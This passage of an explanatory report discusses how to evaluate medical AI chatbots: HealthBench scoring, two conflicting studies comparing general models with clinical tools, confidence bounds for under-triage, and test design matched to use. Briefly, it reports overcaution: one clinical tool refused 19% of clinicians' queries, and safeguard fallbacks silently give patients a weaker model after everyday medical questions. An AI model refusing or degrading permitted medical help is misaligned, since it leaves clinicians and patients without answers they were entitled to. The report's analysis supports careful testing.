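| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.4 | 1,930 | 55.8 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 58.7 | 2,285 | 57.0 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 | 64.7 |

Astra ranks third on HealthBench without the length adjustment and first with it. The winner depends on the size of the penalty, and Astra overtakes GPT-5.6 Terra once the penalty exceeds about 1.7 points per 500 characters. After the adjustment, all five models score within three points of each other, and differences that small are a poor basis for choosing a model to advise patients.

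OpenAI thinks HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models, meaning the remaining differences are mostly noise. It recommends HealthBench Professional instead, where Astra has a clear lead, and reports that gains there have predicted gains in its other internal tests much better. But HealthBench Professional consists of clinicians' tasks. OpenAI also reports that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, and most of them are presumably not clinicians.

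OpenAI has some tests that are closer to how patients behave. In its tests on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, simulated users hold long conversations with the model and respond to what it writes. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's safety policies, not the share of conversations in which every message complies. If 99% of messages were safe and failures were independent, about one in ten conversations would contain an unsafe message after ten replies (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10). Even a score per conversation would not show how often ordinary users get unsafe replies, because the scenarios are difficult by design.

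These tests all grade what the model writes. OpenAI's June report on its progress in health also includes physicians' ratings and automatic checks of live conversations for factual errors, but it gives no figures on whether users understood the advice, sought care or got better.

The model with the published score may also not be the one that replies to patients. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes "fallbacks", in which the company's product switches to a less capable model after a biology-related question. Everyday questions about symptoms and laboratory results could trigger them. Anthropic reports that an update in August cut these fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. Fable 5's refusals on MedQA were a visible form of the same problem, but a patient might get a weaker answer without realising why. Buyers should therefore test the product that patients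 will use, with its safeguards switched on, and repeat the test after updates.

### General models against clinical tools

Hospitals can also buy AI tools built for clinicians. Two of the best known, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, rely on language models, and their makers promote them as better suited to medicine than a general chatbot.

Vishwanath and colleagues (2026), in *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, compared specialized clinical AI tools with three general models. They tested the systems on 500 MedQA questions, 500 single-turn HealthBench prompts and 100 queries that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had typed into its private version of GPT. For the 100 clinician queries, three clinicians from a panel of 12 rated each reply on a scale of 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and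 clarity, without knowing which system had written it. The first two columns of scores come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, and the last from the study's peer-review file.

| System | MedQA, % correct | HealthBench, out of 100 | Clinicians' queries, 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
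| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The five systems ranked in the same order on MedQA and on the clinicians' queries, and HealthBench differed only in placing GPT-5.2 above Gemini. This is evidence that exam scores can at least predict how clinicians will rate answers to clinicians' questions.

This evidence is limited, though. On the clinicians' queries, every statistically significant difference was between a general model and one of the lower-scoring systems, so the order within each group could be due to chance. A test that ranked the five systems at random would put the three general models in the top three places one time in ten. The size of the gaps also differed between benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 beat OpenEvidence by three questions out of 500 on MedQA but by 14 points on HealthBench, and a buyer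 with only the MedQA scores would have had no reason to expect the larger gap.

One peer reviewer objected strongly to the first version of the study, which used only MedQA and HealthBench. OpenAI had built HealthBench, an OpenAI model did all the grading, and an OpenAI model was among those tested. Vishwanath and colleagues then replaced the single judge with a panel of three models and added the clinicians' queries, which no model could have seen in training. The three judges were also the three general models being tested, and the team agreed to treat the clinicians' ratings as its main evidence.

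All 12 clinicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools, but their agreement on individual replies was only slightly better than chance. Even so, their scores for a given reply were usually within one point of each other. The systems did not differ significantly in how often they produced harmful content or made things up. UpToDate refused 19% of the queries, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models and OpenEvidence. OpenEvidence scored lowest on clarity, which the team interpreted as a problem of communication rather than knowledge.

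#### A second study with the opposite result

Within weeks, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found that physicians preferred OpenEvidence. They took 620 questions that physicians had sent to OpenEvidence and had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers in their own specialty. For each system they calculated

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons,

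so that a system that won as often as it lost would get zero. For accuracy, OpenEvidence got +24.7%, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1% and GPT-5.5 −21.1%. Many comparisons were ties. When physicians compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, they judged OpenEvidence more accurate 45.0% of the time and GPT-5.5 14.7% of the time, which leaves about 40% with no preference.

In both studies, the questions came from the same kind of product as the one that performed best. Clinicians may take different questions to a general chatbot and to a medical reference tool, and each product may be better at the questions it usually gets. This cannot fully explain why the results differ, because Feng and colleagues also used 187 questions from HealthBench, and physicians still preferred OpenEvidence on those, by a smaller margin. On the sample of HealthBench prompts that Vishwanath's team had used, OpenEvidence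 scored 25 points below GPT-5.2.

The teams also scored answers differently, one rating each answer separately and the other comparing answers side by side. The NYU team had to use OpenEvidence through its website, whereas Feng's team had direct access to the software, which avoided cut-off or badly formatted text. The second study mostly used newer versions of the general models. Answer length mattered too. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, and every system won more accuracy comparisons than it lost when its answer was the longer one.

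Neither study is free of commercial interests. OpenEvidence ran the survey for Feng's study and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, but only 149 completed the evaluation, and about half of those had OpenEvidence accounts. The preference was weaker, but still present, among those without accounts. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence has called for the retraction of the NYU study. The company alleges that the researchers had asked for access to its software to power a competing product and did not disclose this. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, stands by the study and says the team disclosed its interests as the rules required.

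The ranking a buyer relies on can reverse when the questions, the graders and the means of access change, even if every question comes from a real clinician. Applying either ranking to patients would be even less safe. One question in Feng's study asks which routine laboratory tests to monitor yearly after bariatric surgery. A patient who had that surgery might ask why they are always tired and might not mention the surgery. Feng's team also excluded follow-up questions, so its results don't show what happens when a patient adds the missing fact later.

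Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher whom Spichak interviewed, found the clinical queries the most compelling part of the NYU study, but she thinks there is not enough evidence that any of these systems improves patients' outcomes.

### How many emergencies a safety test needs

A buyer who wants a chatbot to advise on urgency needs to know how often it under-triages emergencies. Suppose that a model handles every emergency in a test correctly. If its true rate of under-triage is p and the test has n independent cases, the chance of a perfect result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

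upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model under-triages none of the four emergency cases in a test, the 95% upper confidence bound on its under-triage rate is still 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53. A model that under-triaged 53% of emergencies would get all four cases right about one time in twenty.

| Emergencies tested, none under-triaged | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
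| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

These are one-sided 95% limits. A single failure among the 300 would raise the last one from 1% to about 1.6%. Whether 1% is acceptable depends on the service. If 10,000 people with emergencies used it in a year, up to 100 of them could be told to wait.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and representative of the emergencies the model will meet, and published tests often violate both assumptions. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added four illnesses to their test of ChatGPT Health, it recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses. Treating these as 128 independent cases gives an upper limit of 2.3%. But they were variants of only four illnesses, and if each illness counts as one case, the limit is 53% again. The appropriate limit is probably between the two, and testing more variants of the same stroke would not narrow that range much.

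Representativeness is harder to check. A test of three hundred textbook emergencies with complete histories could show that a model rarely under-triages such cases, but not that it would do as well with a person who writes "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" and forgets to mention diabetes. A profile of the questions, as Rajkomar and colleagues propose, would at least show a buyer which kinds of case the test contains.

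A model that sent everyone to hospital would get a perfect score on a test made up only of emergencies. A buyer therefore needs a second large test set, made up of minor complaints, and has to decide beforehand how many unnecessary hospital visits to accept for each emergency caught.

### Matching the test to the use

The right test depends on who will use the system and what they will do with the reply. Much of the published evidence applies to clinicians looking up facts. MedQA can reveal large gaps in a model's knowledge at almost no cost. A hospital can then collect 100 or so queries from its own staff and have clinicians rate the replies blind, as the NYU team did. It should assign graders queries in their own specialties, as Feng's team did, and count refusals separately, because declining to answer is appropriate in some cases and a fault in others.

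Such a test can tolerate some errors, because a clinician is trained to notice a strange answer and can look up the source. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician, told Spichak that OpenEvidence gives better answers than general models, but he also thinks it would be "crazy" to follow its every recommendation for every patient. Patients are much less able to judge which recommendations to follow.

A single-turn test can come fairly close to real use when the task is explaining a document to a patient. A scan report or discharge letter already contains most of the facts, so the model has less need to ask for them. BRIDGE, Mass General Brigham's benchmark, is relevant to the first part of this task, reading the document correctly. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* reports that BRIDGE covers 87 tasks from real clinical data in nine languages, and that even the strongest models were unreliable on the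 tasks that resemble everyday documentation.

Clinicians can check an explanation for errors and omissions, but testing whether patients understand it requires patients. A suitable test would give one group the document alone and another group the document with the model's explanation, then ask both groups what the result means and what they should do next. The documents should include an alarming term for something harmless and a mild phrase for something that needs prompt follow-up. Asking people whether they liked the explanation would not be enough, as the lay ratings in Afolabi and colleagues' study showed.

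Advice on urgency needs the most testing, because a wrong reply can do harm within hours and the patient may act on it without consulting anyone. Scores on exam questions and clinicians' queries can rule out a model that lacks medical knowledge, but are otherwise of little use here. A developer could begin with messages in patients' own words that leave out a decisive fact, and use a simulated patient who reveals that fact only when asked. The model should answer in free text, and the scoring should distinguish "today" from "within 48 hours", which the four-level scale in the ChatGPT Health test did not do.

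A model that does well there could go on to a trial with members of the public, like the one in Oxford. The trial should measure the level of care people choose, since the advice is meant to improve that decision. Only then would it make sense to let patients use the model for their own symptoms, at first with a clinician watching, as in the AMIE study, and with records of what happened afterwards.

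Running the cheap tests first protects people from models that fail those tests, but a model that passes still needs the trial. The same is true whenever the developer updates the model. Rerunning 300 written cases takes little time, and a worse result is a good reason to hold back the update. An unchanged result is a weaker reason to release it, because the new version may ask fewer questions or bury its main advice in a longer reply. No patient reads the replies to written cases, so the cases would not show whether patients still acted on that advice.
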